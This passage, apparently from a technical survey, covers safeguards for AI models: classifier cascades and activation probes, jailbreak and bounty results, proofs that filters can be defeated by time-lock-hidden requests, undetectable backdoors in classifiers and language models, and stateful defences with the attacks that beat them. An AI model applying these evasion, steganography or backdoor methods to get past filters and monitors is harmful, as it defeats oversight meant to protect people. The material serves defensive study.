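| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

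The separate filters in the top row are a newer build than the one Sharma and colleagues described, so they refuse 0.073% of traffic rather than 0.38%. The final system refuses somewhat less traffic than this newer build and costs much less to run.

### A cheap check for everyone and an expensive one for a few

The exchange filter used 50% more computation than the filters it replaced, because a larger model now had to process every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with a cascade. A small filter screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the small filter uses some extra computation but doesn't bother the user, so the developers can make the small filter very sensitive.

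In the first cascade, the small filter was about a third of the size of the large one and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic. If screening everything with the large filter takes 1 unit of computation, the cascade takes 0.33 units for the small filter and 0.10 for the large one, or 0.43 in total. The measured reduction was larger, a factor of 5.4, because the researchers had also moved to a newer model and made their software more efficient.

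The paid testers found five serious vulnerabilities in the cascade, but none of their attacks drew answers to all the questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. **Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and much effort.** Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, and only for the cascade, not the final system. Bounty results show what participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

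### Probes on the model's internal activations

The final system replaces the small filter with something far cheaper. While a language model writes, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe turns these into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers set in training, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Apart from σ, the calculation is the same as in the earlier linear image classifier, with activations in place of pixel values. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate filter takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

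Training a probe to work while the answer is still growing is awkward. The label applies to the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins with perfectly harmless text. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling that beginning harmless. The researchers instead weight the error at each token t in proportion to

exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. A token with an average score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can call the harmless beginning harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is very costly. Averaging over 16 tokens also stops one odd word from blocking an answer.

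The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. It performed nearly as well as a separate filter made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The probe and the filter agreed less in their scores than two separate filters did, so combining them comes closer to the independence that the argument for layers depends on. However, none of the recorded attackers was trying to fool this probe.

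In the final system, the probe scores everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate filter. For that traffic, the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_filter

Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange filter. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

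The final system had the lowest rate of the four, with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but with numbers this small it could easily be no more secure than the other two that read the whole exchange. The evidence that it is cheaper is much stronger.

Automated attackers can send far more queries than people do. Davies and colleagues showed that one-bit feedback was enough to defeat two filters in commercial use in November 2025, Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The attacks took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter and 800,000 against OpenAI's, sent from accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary customer might lose their account long before sending that many, so a filter's security depends partly on whether the operator notices repeated blocks and acts on them.

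### Claude Fable in 2026

Anthropic has since used the same design against computer crime, where it is harder to separate harmful requests from useful ones. In June, it announced two versions of one model in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was for everyone and had strict filters, while Mythos was for a small group of approved organisations and had some of the filters removed. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

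Anthropic set the filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which counts queries instead of sessions and covers different topics. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% by August but still barred some virology and toxicology work that has both harmful and legitimate uses.

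SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. A jailbreak also prompted the US government to impose export controls. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned at the start of July, Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique, so it matters little to an attacker who has to find a new one anyway.

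Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, gives fuller results. A probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity, and a separate filter then helps decide what to block. The tests included:

- **An automated attacker from Anthropic.** It could make 400 calls to the model per task, was told when the filters had blocked it, and could go back and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had.
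- **Trajectory Labs.** Its testers spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a working attack program from Fable 5.1 alone.
- **10a Labs.** It sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- **Gray Swan.** Its automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both of them on topics that also have legitimate uses.

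Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking these filters is extremely difficult but not impossible, and that it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak. A critical jailbreak must be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective on many tasks and a large improvement on what attackers can already do. The finding therefore does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. The attackers also had few queries. Anthropic's own attacker had less than a thousandth of the 660,000 queries used in the attack on the Sonnet 4.5 filter.

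Trajectory Labs' partial successes show that even an exchange filter can miss harm spread across several conversations. In ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each permissible, and never gave Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four of these sessions produced a working attack program, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts. Detecting the harm would have required looking across conversations with both models, whereas the harm that separate input and output filters missed was visible once a prompt and its answer were read together. Anthropic may have no control over the second model.

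All of these testers were query-only attackers. A white-box attacker would have an easier task. A filter is an ordinary neural network and a probe is a simple formula applied to the model's activations, so the attacker could compute gradients through both and see exactly how close each attempt came to the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded activation monitors by disguising the activations.

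Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest versions, which are again the same underlying model with different safeguards. An attacker who stole Fable's weights and ran them without the filters would therefore also have Mythos.

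## Can a filter outside the model be enough in principle?

Like a query-only attacker, a filter around a language model has access to the prompts and answers but not to the computation in between. If another company trained the model, the people building the filter may be limited to the same access. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that such a filter can't come with a guarantee that holds for every model if the filter has much less computing time than the model, or if the harm is hard to judge. Both proofs assume that a certain kind of cryptography is secure.

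### Messages that take time to read

The proofs use a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 to keep a message unreadable until a later time. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to solve it. Extra processors don't shorten that time, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. They then pick a random number r below n and decide how many steps, t, the solver should need. The solution is

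s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. The sender knows p and q, and can therefore replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little here, and anyone can factor 77. But if n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, the sender needs about 3,000 multiplications, while the solver needs a billion.

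### A prompt that a fast filter cannot read

Ball and colleagues start with any language model M and any source G of varied, innocent prompts. They prove that there is a modified model M′, and a source G′ of harmful prompts, with these properties:

- M′ treats nearly all prompts from G exactly as M would.
- Each prompt from G′ contains a hidden harmful request, which M′ finds and answers.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell the two kinds of prompt apart much better than by guessing.

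To make a harmful prompt, G′ first encrypts the request with the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together form a string of ones and zeros that looks random. G′ then uses this string to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt.

This is possible because a language model picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. Suppose the next word is "the" with probability 1/2, and "a" or "my" with probability 1/4 each. A program could choose "the" if the next random bit is 0, "a" if the next two are 10, and "my" if they are 11. Anyone who knows the probabilities can work back from the words to the bits. If the bits come from an encrypted request instead of a random number generator, the prompt still reads like any other prompt from G.

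M′ recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that lacks time for the t steps needed to solve the puzzle can inspect only an ordinary-looking prompt. If it could reliably identify the harmful prompts, it could also distinguish an encrypted request from random bits without solving the puzzle, so the puzzle would not be secure.

The filter would be too slow even if it contained a full copy of M′ and a description of G′, so the argument does not depend on the model being secret. Access to the weights would instead help the defender by giving them a chance to notice before release that M′ contains a puzzle solver.

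### How far the theorem reaches

Ball and colleagues concede that M′ may be contrived. They prove that every model has a modified version that a fast prompt filter can't protect, but not that any deployed model behaves like this. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running automated contracts, in which someone stole over $60 million through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, though we can infer little from it about how likely a model like M′ is.

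The theorem implies that a company selling a fast prompt filter can't guarantee that the filter will protect a model the company can only query, because the model might be an M′.

The formal version of the theorem also requires a larger gap in speed than the informal one suggests. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is some constant below 1 (not the perturbation budget). If ε were 1/2 and t were a billion, that would mean fewer than about 32,000 steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing time would run far too long for the theorem to cover it. Such a filter might still fail in practice, since nobody knows a much faster way to solve the puzzle.

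The hidden request is also very short. Its length grows only with the logarithm of the puzzle's security parameter, so it works more like an index into a list of harmful requests already stored in M′. The prompt around it would be long, because with a 2,048-bit n, the puzzle alone takes up at least 4,000 bits, or 2,000 words at two bits per word.

M′ gives the hidden request the same answer that M would give if the request were made openly. A filter that recognises harmful answers could therefore still block that answer, so **the theorem rules out relying on a prompt filter alone, but not necessarily on a pipeline that also checks the output**.

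The imbalance in computing time is common in practice, even if M′ isn't. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) explains that filters have to decide quickly after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at length. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that attackers can exploit this imbalance in production systems without modifying the model.

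### When the harm is hard to judge

An output filter has more information to use, since it can read both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about such filters, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

This argument needs a different assumption, that neither the model nor the filter can consult a "harmfulness oracle", which gives every answer a harm score. The oracle stands for the real world, where the damage shows up only after someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

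The proof reuses the time-lock puzzle, this time with the model as the sender. The model can quickly make a puzzle that would take it far too long to solve, then hide that puzzle in an ordinary-looking answer. The oracle solves the puzzle and scores the answer by what it finds. No efficient filter can tell these answers from harmless ones.

This oracle is at least as contrived as M′. Ball and colleagues build it for the proof, and its definition of harm depends on a calculation that nobody could carry out. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Someone who asks a chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe needs an answer they can read, and a filter with the same knowledge can usually read it too. The theorem is more relevant to long plans or large programs from very capable systems, whose effects may be hard for anyone to predict. The theorem can't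 settle whether a filter could judge those, because that depends on the plans and programs themselves.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Ball and colleagues also consider models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no efficient prompt filter works, even one more powerful than the model. Someone would have to build the key into the model first.

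Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study how a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor in a classifier. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers advice on which small details of their application to change so that the bank always approves it.

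An attacker who has the backdoor's key can slightly change any input to get the answer they want. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the model from an honestly trained one by sending queries. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell them apart even with the architecture, weights and training data. Both terms describe the defender's access to the model, since the attacker already has the key.

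Digital signatures provide the first kind. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones.

Suppose an outside company trained the marketplace's firearm classifier, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. The company could add a check that reads the last binary digit of 4,000 pixel values as a signature and the rest of the image as the message it signs. If the signature is valid, the classifier labels the photograph "allowed", and otherwise it works normally. A seller who buys a signature changes at most 4,000 of the image's 268,203 pixel values, each by one brightness level. The usual perturbation budget allows changes of up to eight levels.

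The marketplace could test the classifier for years without detecting the backdoor, because finding even one photograph on which it differs from an honest classifier would require forging a signature. The backdoor works with any classifier. It also undermines tests of robust accuracy, since a classifier could withstand every attack that testers try even though whoever holds the key can turn any photograph into an adversarial example.

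Reading the weights doesn't help anyone forge a signature either, but it might reveal that the classifier contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check from someone who can read the weights.

### Backdoors that survive inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability only for much simpler models. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer that uses random Fourier features:

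h(x) = sign[Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))]

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A cosine changes sign when its input shifts by half a turn. A dishonest trainer can draw the "random" numbers so that one secret change to x shifts the input of every cosine by about half a turn, plus some whole number of turns. Every cosine then changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer.

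The trainer can use the training data and algorithm that the customer asked for, and tamper only with the random numbers. Distinguishing these numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. But the same secret change works for every input, so anyone who has an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to find the change and use the backdoor too. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because each new image needs a new signature.

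Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They describe these results as a proof of concept. Modern networks usually have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so a backdoor planted in the initial weights might not survive. But Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the signature backdoor can survive further training, because any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

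*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks by assuming that developers obfuscate them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. An honest company might do this to protect its methods or its training data. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a dishonest company could then include a backdoor that nobody can detect from the weights, and that seeing inputs altered to trigger it doesn't help anyone make new ones. They also extend the attack to language models. Words have no last binary digit to change, so this version uses messages hidden in the text. They describe these constructions as purely theoretical.

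### The assumptions behind the proofs

Each of these results depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve in the time available. The problems differ, so progress in solving one would not necessarily affect the others.

| Result | What the defender may have | What must be hard or secure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filters fail | Much less computing time than the model | Time-lock puzzles based on RSA numbers |
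| Prompt filters fail against a model with a key | Any efficient filter | Reversing some easy calculation (shared key), or public-key encryption |
| Output filters fail | More computing time than the model, but no way to measure harm | Time-lock puzzles based on RSA numbers |
| Signature backdoor | Queries only | Reversing some easy calculation |
| Random Fourier backdoor | Weights and training data | Finding short vectors in lattices |
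| Random ReLU backdoor | Weights and training data | Finding a hidden pattern in random data |
| Backdoor in an obfuscated network | Weights | A strong form of obfuscation, and reversing some easy calculation |

RSA numbers are products of two large primes, and the RSA encryption system depends on the difficulty of factoring them. A filter that could factor n quickly could use the sender's shortcut to solve the time-lock puzzle. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but did not name the systems affected. Commentators quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) disagree about whether RSA is one of them. Ball and colleagues mention lattice-based time-lock puzzles as an alternative, but leave open whether their proof would work with those.

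The random Fourier backdoor relies on unstructured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with no additional special structure. Anthropic published separate results on lattices in November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, says some of these results strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

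### What a defender can do instead

A defender who can't detect a harmful request hidden in a prompt might still destroy it by rewording every prompt. But Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark, a hidden mark in a model's text, can survive a certain kind of editing, then a harmful request can be hidden in a prompt so that it survives the same editing. For image classifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers. This removes a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

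A customer could ask the company for a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training algorithm, and could also supply the random numbers for the training. That would rule out the random Fourier backdoor. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach doesn't suit a customer who relies on the company's expertise to design the algorithm.

**Using a filter as capable as the model.** With enough computing time, a filter can solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to align the filter, and might as well use it in place of the model. They make the same objection to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' proposal to guard AI agents with "Scientist AIs", which explain the world but pursue no goals. The objection is weaker if the filter only has to answer yes or no, because a developer might trust a model with that narrow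 job even if it is too slow or too limited to serve customers. The computing time is harder to reduce. A cascade like Anthropic's wouldn't help, because its small first filter wouldn't flag prompts from G′.

Limiting the model to fewer than t steps per prompt would prevent it, like the filter, from solving the puzzle. But long reasoning is part of what makes a model useful, so a limit tight enough to match a fast filter would make the model much less capable. A model that has a key could also still decrypt a hidden request within the limit, because decryption with the key is quick.

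**Reading the model's internal state.** Ball and colleagues conclude that filters need access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) likewise argues that separate guard models are the best option for a defender with query access, but that they miss the information inside the model. The activation probes in Anthropic's filters already use some of that information. Against M′, such a monitor would not have to solve the puzzle, because M′ solves it and then has the decrypted request in its memory.

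The backdoor theorems don't rule out a monitor that reads the model's activations. They concern an inspector who examines a model before seeing any altered input, whereas a monitor can read the activations that an altered input produces. But a dishonest developer could also design a model whose activations are hard to interpret, so reading them is a better defence for a company that trained its own model than for a customer who bought one.

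## Can a service recognise an attack from its queries?

The defences described so far assess each photograph, prompt or conversation by itself. But a query-only attacker often sends thousands of queries before one succeeds, and the operator receives all of them. A stateful defence stores earlier queries and uses them to assess new ones, so it can stop an attack before any query succeeds.

### Why attacks leave a trace

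To estimate a gradient or follow a decision boundary, an attacker has to send the model many slightly different versions of one picture. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen photographs.

Monitoring queries can't reveal a white-box attack, because the defender never sees what the attacker computes offline. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stated this limit when they proposed an early stateful defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (a different Chen from the author of HopSkipJump). Their defence also misses transfer attacks that need no queries beforehand, so they suggested also training the classifier on adversarial examples made with other models.

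A stateful defence adds four parts to the model it protects. A feature extractor reduces each query to a short description, a store keeps the descriptions of past queries, and a similarity test compares each new query with the store. The fourth part is the action the service takes when a new query is too close to earlier ones. The table shows the choices in two early designs for images.

| | Chen, Carlini and Wagner's design | Blacklight |
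|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A neural network | 50 hashes |
| Store | One per account | One for all accounts |
| Similarity test | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | More than 25 hashes in common with any one earlier query |
| Response | Close the account | Reject the query |

### Closing the attacker's account

Chen and colleagues trained a network to give similar-looking images similar descriptions. They compared these descriptions instead of pixels because a small shift or rotation changes almost every pixel value without changing what the picture shows. They set the alarm threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger it if someone sent the whole training set as queries.

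They measure security by the number of accounts an attacker has to open, since the attacker loses one account with each alarm. They assume that opening a new account requires something such as a fee, a valid credit card or a phone number.

The similarity test needs about 50 related queries before it can raise an alarm, and the defence clears the account's history after each alarm. An attacker can then continue from another account. Li and colleagues found that the defence flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, and that attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later reported that attacks needed an average of 21 accounts with HopSkipJump, three with SurFree, a newer label-only attack, and two with Square.

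### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight has one store for all customers, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. To make a fingerprint of an image, it:

1. rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 brightness levels, which removes most tiny changes;
2. cuts the image into overlapping strips, which for a CIFAR-10 photograph means 3,053 strips of 20 values each;
3. turns each strip into a hash, a number that nobody can convert back into the strip;
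4. keeps the 50 hashes that rank highest in numerical order.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 strips, so two nearly identical images usually share most of their 50 hashes. The hashes also depend on a secret random number, which is a good secret by Kerckhoffs's standards because the defender replaces it whenever the store resets.

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to reject queries instead of banning accounts, partly because attackers can easily create new accounts and partly because a false alarm then blocks only one query from an honest customer. They tested it against NES, HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and a score-based attack called ECO on four image collections. Blacklight detected every attack, most within two to seven queries. The Boundary Attack took 19 to 48 queries to detect because it starts from a different picture. None of the attackers succeeded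 within 100,000 queries, even though they kept going after each rejection. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images triggered a false alarm.

The store can't grow forever, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing it about once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and wait for the next reset, but they estimate that even the fastest attack they tested on CIFAR-10 would then take about three years.

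### What a rejection reveals

**An attacker can learn from each rejection that two of its images were too similar.** Feng and colleagues' attacker uses the rejections to find the smallest change that the service usually accepts, then runs an ordinary attack with changes of that size. If the service still rejects a query, the attacker replaces it with another random one.

They attacked four stateful defences and reached a success rate of at least 99% against each of them with at least one attack. Against Blacklight, the unmodified attacks had all scored 0%. The table gives the results of the adapted versions, with ε = 0.05 and at most 100,000 queries per image. (SurFree, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack used a different measure of distance from NES and Square.)

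| Attack | Feedback | Success on CIFAR-10 | Average queries | Success on ImageNet | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Label | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary | Label | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. An NES attack needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost of an attack at between less than $1 and about $18, based on the prices image services charged.

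Making Blacklight's similarity test stricter raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of images, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attacker measured the new threshold and made larger changes. When Blacklight ran together with another stateful defence, the Square attack succeeded 95% of the time.

The service could hide its rejections by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker might recognise the random labels from their statistics, and that an honest customer who sent the same photograph twice could get a wrong answer the second time.

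### Claims of complete protection

The developers of three later defences reported that Feng and colleagues' attack never succeeded against those defences. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three with attackers who could see scores.

GWAD tries to detect attacks from patterns in how consecutive queries differ. Its developers had not tested it with the usual ℓ∞ limit on pixel changes. With that limit set to ε = 0.05, the ordinary Square attack fooled the classifier on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries.

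QPA links similar queries into a graph and checks the whole graph for signs of an attack. Against it, a version of the Square attack that changes 150 squares at once succeeded on 59.5% of ImageNet images in one run and 67.5% after four restarts. It reached 96% with more restarts and ε raised to 0.09. Each restart assumes that the service has cleared its stored queries. QPA's developers had estimated that an attacker who waited for the daily resets would need 333 days, but at one run a day, the first run and four restarts would take five days.

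AdvQDet did best. It uses a neural network trained to recognise altered copies of an image, and it usually detects an attack within three queries. It answers a suspicious query with the label of the most similar earlier query. Feng and colleagues' attack needs some of its queries to go undetected, but AdvQDet flagged more than 99% of them, so the attacker had almost nothing to learn from.

Ali and colleagues had more success by replacing the target photograph's border with that of a different picture in every query and restoring the original border only at the end. This attack succeeded on 21% of ImageNet images in one run and 39% after nine restarts, both at ε = 0.05, the limit AdvQDet's developers had used. These results refute the claim of complete protection, though AdvQDet still stopped most of the attacks. The highest success rate, 75.5%, required 21 restarts and ε = 0.09, a larger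 limit than the original claim covered.

Random cropping made the attack harder because it often removed part of the borrowed border. Cropping cut the 39% figure to 21.5% and the 75.5% figure to 49%.

### Telling an attack from a surveillance camera

Honest customers can send similar pictures too. A security camera produces a long series of nearly identical frames, and several marketplace sellers may upload the same manufacturer's photograph. AdvQDet was especially prone to false alarms on traffic signs. At one setting, it wrongly matched every speed-limit-20 sign in the test to a different sign, and at a stricter setting it still did this to a third of them. Because AdvQDet answers a matched query with the earlier query's label, these false alarms can also produce wrong answers.

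*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test that uses the classifier's scores (soft labels). In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score of the original class tends to drift as the attacker makes progress. The scores of ordinary camera frames should vary without such a trend. The defence first collects a group of similar queries. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, to their scores and raises an alarm only if it finds such dependence.

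This reduced the false-alarm rate on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and camera frames from 42% with Blacklight to 6%, while detecting nearly all attack queries. Blacklight's 42% is far above the 0.1% that Li and colleagues reported, mainly because their tests didn't include camera frames. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what customers normally send.

The second test needs at least 15 similar queries, and the whole defence took an average of 45 queries to detect an attack on ImageNet. Square needed a median of 11 queries to fool an undefended ResNet-50, so many such attacks would finish before the second test could begin.

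Lee and colleagues also tried Feng and colleagues' method against their own first test, on 20 images from each of two collections, and it never succeeded. Their version of the method was probably weaker than the original, because in the same experiment it also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached 82% and 98% with the same two attacks. Lee and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the scores, for example by sending the noisy copies for one gradient estimate in random order.

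### Grouping prompts by meaning

Stateful defences are harder to build for language models. An attacker can reword a prompt completely without changing its meaning, and honest users often ask similar questions. The defence therefore has to compare prompts by meaning and then decide whether a group of similar prompts is harmful.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for detecting attackers who split a computer crime among many accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. Anthropic had reported that attackers used its coding agent in this way against thirty targets. In tests, an ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of such attacks. The new monitor, which compared conversations across accounts, caught them about 30% earlier, though this advantage shrank as harmless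 traffic grew.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, adapted this monitor to stop attackers who refine a jailbreak over many queries. Their version works as follows:

1. A filter judges each prompt by itself, as usual.
2. An embedding model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
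3. The prompt joins the most similar cluster of earlier prompts, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough.
4. When a cluster contains five different prompts, a second language model reads them together and decides whether they are part of an attack. If so, the system blocks that cluster and every later prompt that falls into it.

The test used 35 harmful requests, and the attacker learned only whether the system had blocked each prompt. The one-bit attack that had defeated Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters succeeded on 77% of the requests against the filter alone and on 0% against the filter with clustering. The success rate of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack, fell from 80% to 9%. Once the system has blocked the attack's clusters, nearly every new attempt gets the same answer, so the attacker can no longer tell which changes help.

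Sabolić and colleagues then adapted both attacks. A clustering defence has three goals, and they found a way to defeat each one:

- **Putting the attack's prompts in the same cluster.** Attacks that kept their prompts apart succeeded on 97% of requests with the one-bit attack and 100% with PAIR.
- **Recognising that a cluster is an attack.** Attacks that misled the second language model succeeded on 100% of requests with either method.
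- **Not blocking too many honest users.** By getting clusters of ordinary questions blocked, an attacker with 250 prompts, or 0.1% of all traffic, raised the share of harmless prompts that the system blocked by 5.2 percentage points.

In the main test of the first goal, the attacker knew the embedding model and the clustering settings, but this knowledge mattered little. With a different embedding model, the one-bit attack still succeeded on 89% to 91% of requests, and with a wrong guess at the similarity threshold it succeeded on 77% to 100% of a smaller set. A second defence, which also compared summaries of the prompts, stopped the unmodified one-bit attack, but the adapted version succeeded 94% of the time.

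Other conditions make it harder to apply these results to commercial systems. The defender had no account data, so it couldn't link prompts from the same customer. The filters were general-purpose models following instructions, whereas Anthropic's are trained for the job. Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemical or biological weapons or drugs. An attack counted as successful once the harmful request got past the defence, even if a language model would not have answered it.

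### What the defence costs honest users

Even when no attack targeted its third goal, the clustering defence blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, ten times the 0.35% that the filter alone blocked. Sabolić and colleagues expect a higher rate in real use because they had removed borderline prompts from the harmless set.

An attacker can deliberately get a chosen topic blocked, a problem that ordinary filters don't have. Because a blocked cluster stays blocked, honest users who ask about that topic lose access too. The operator could unblock clusters after a while, but that would give jailbreakers another chance.

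Storage requirements are small by comparison. Li and colleagues estimate about 2 gigabytes for a million Blacklight fingerprints, and AdvQDet's developers estimate 95 gigabytes for a million users with 100 queries each. Checking can also be fast. Blacklight can compare an image with 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds, and Brown and colleagues report a negligible delay for about 99% of traffic, because their second language model reads only the suspicious groups. Sabolić and colleagues did not measure the resources needed to run their version.

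Privacy is a bigger concern for text than for images. Blacklight stores only hashes, which don't reveal the customer's picture. The clustering defence keeps up to 256 readable prompts per cluster, and its second model processes prompts from different users together. In the version with summaries, the judging model receives only the summaries, but another model still has to process each original prompt to produce them.

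### What bans and identity checks add

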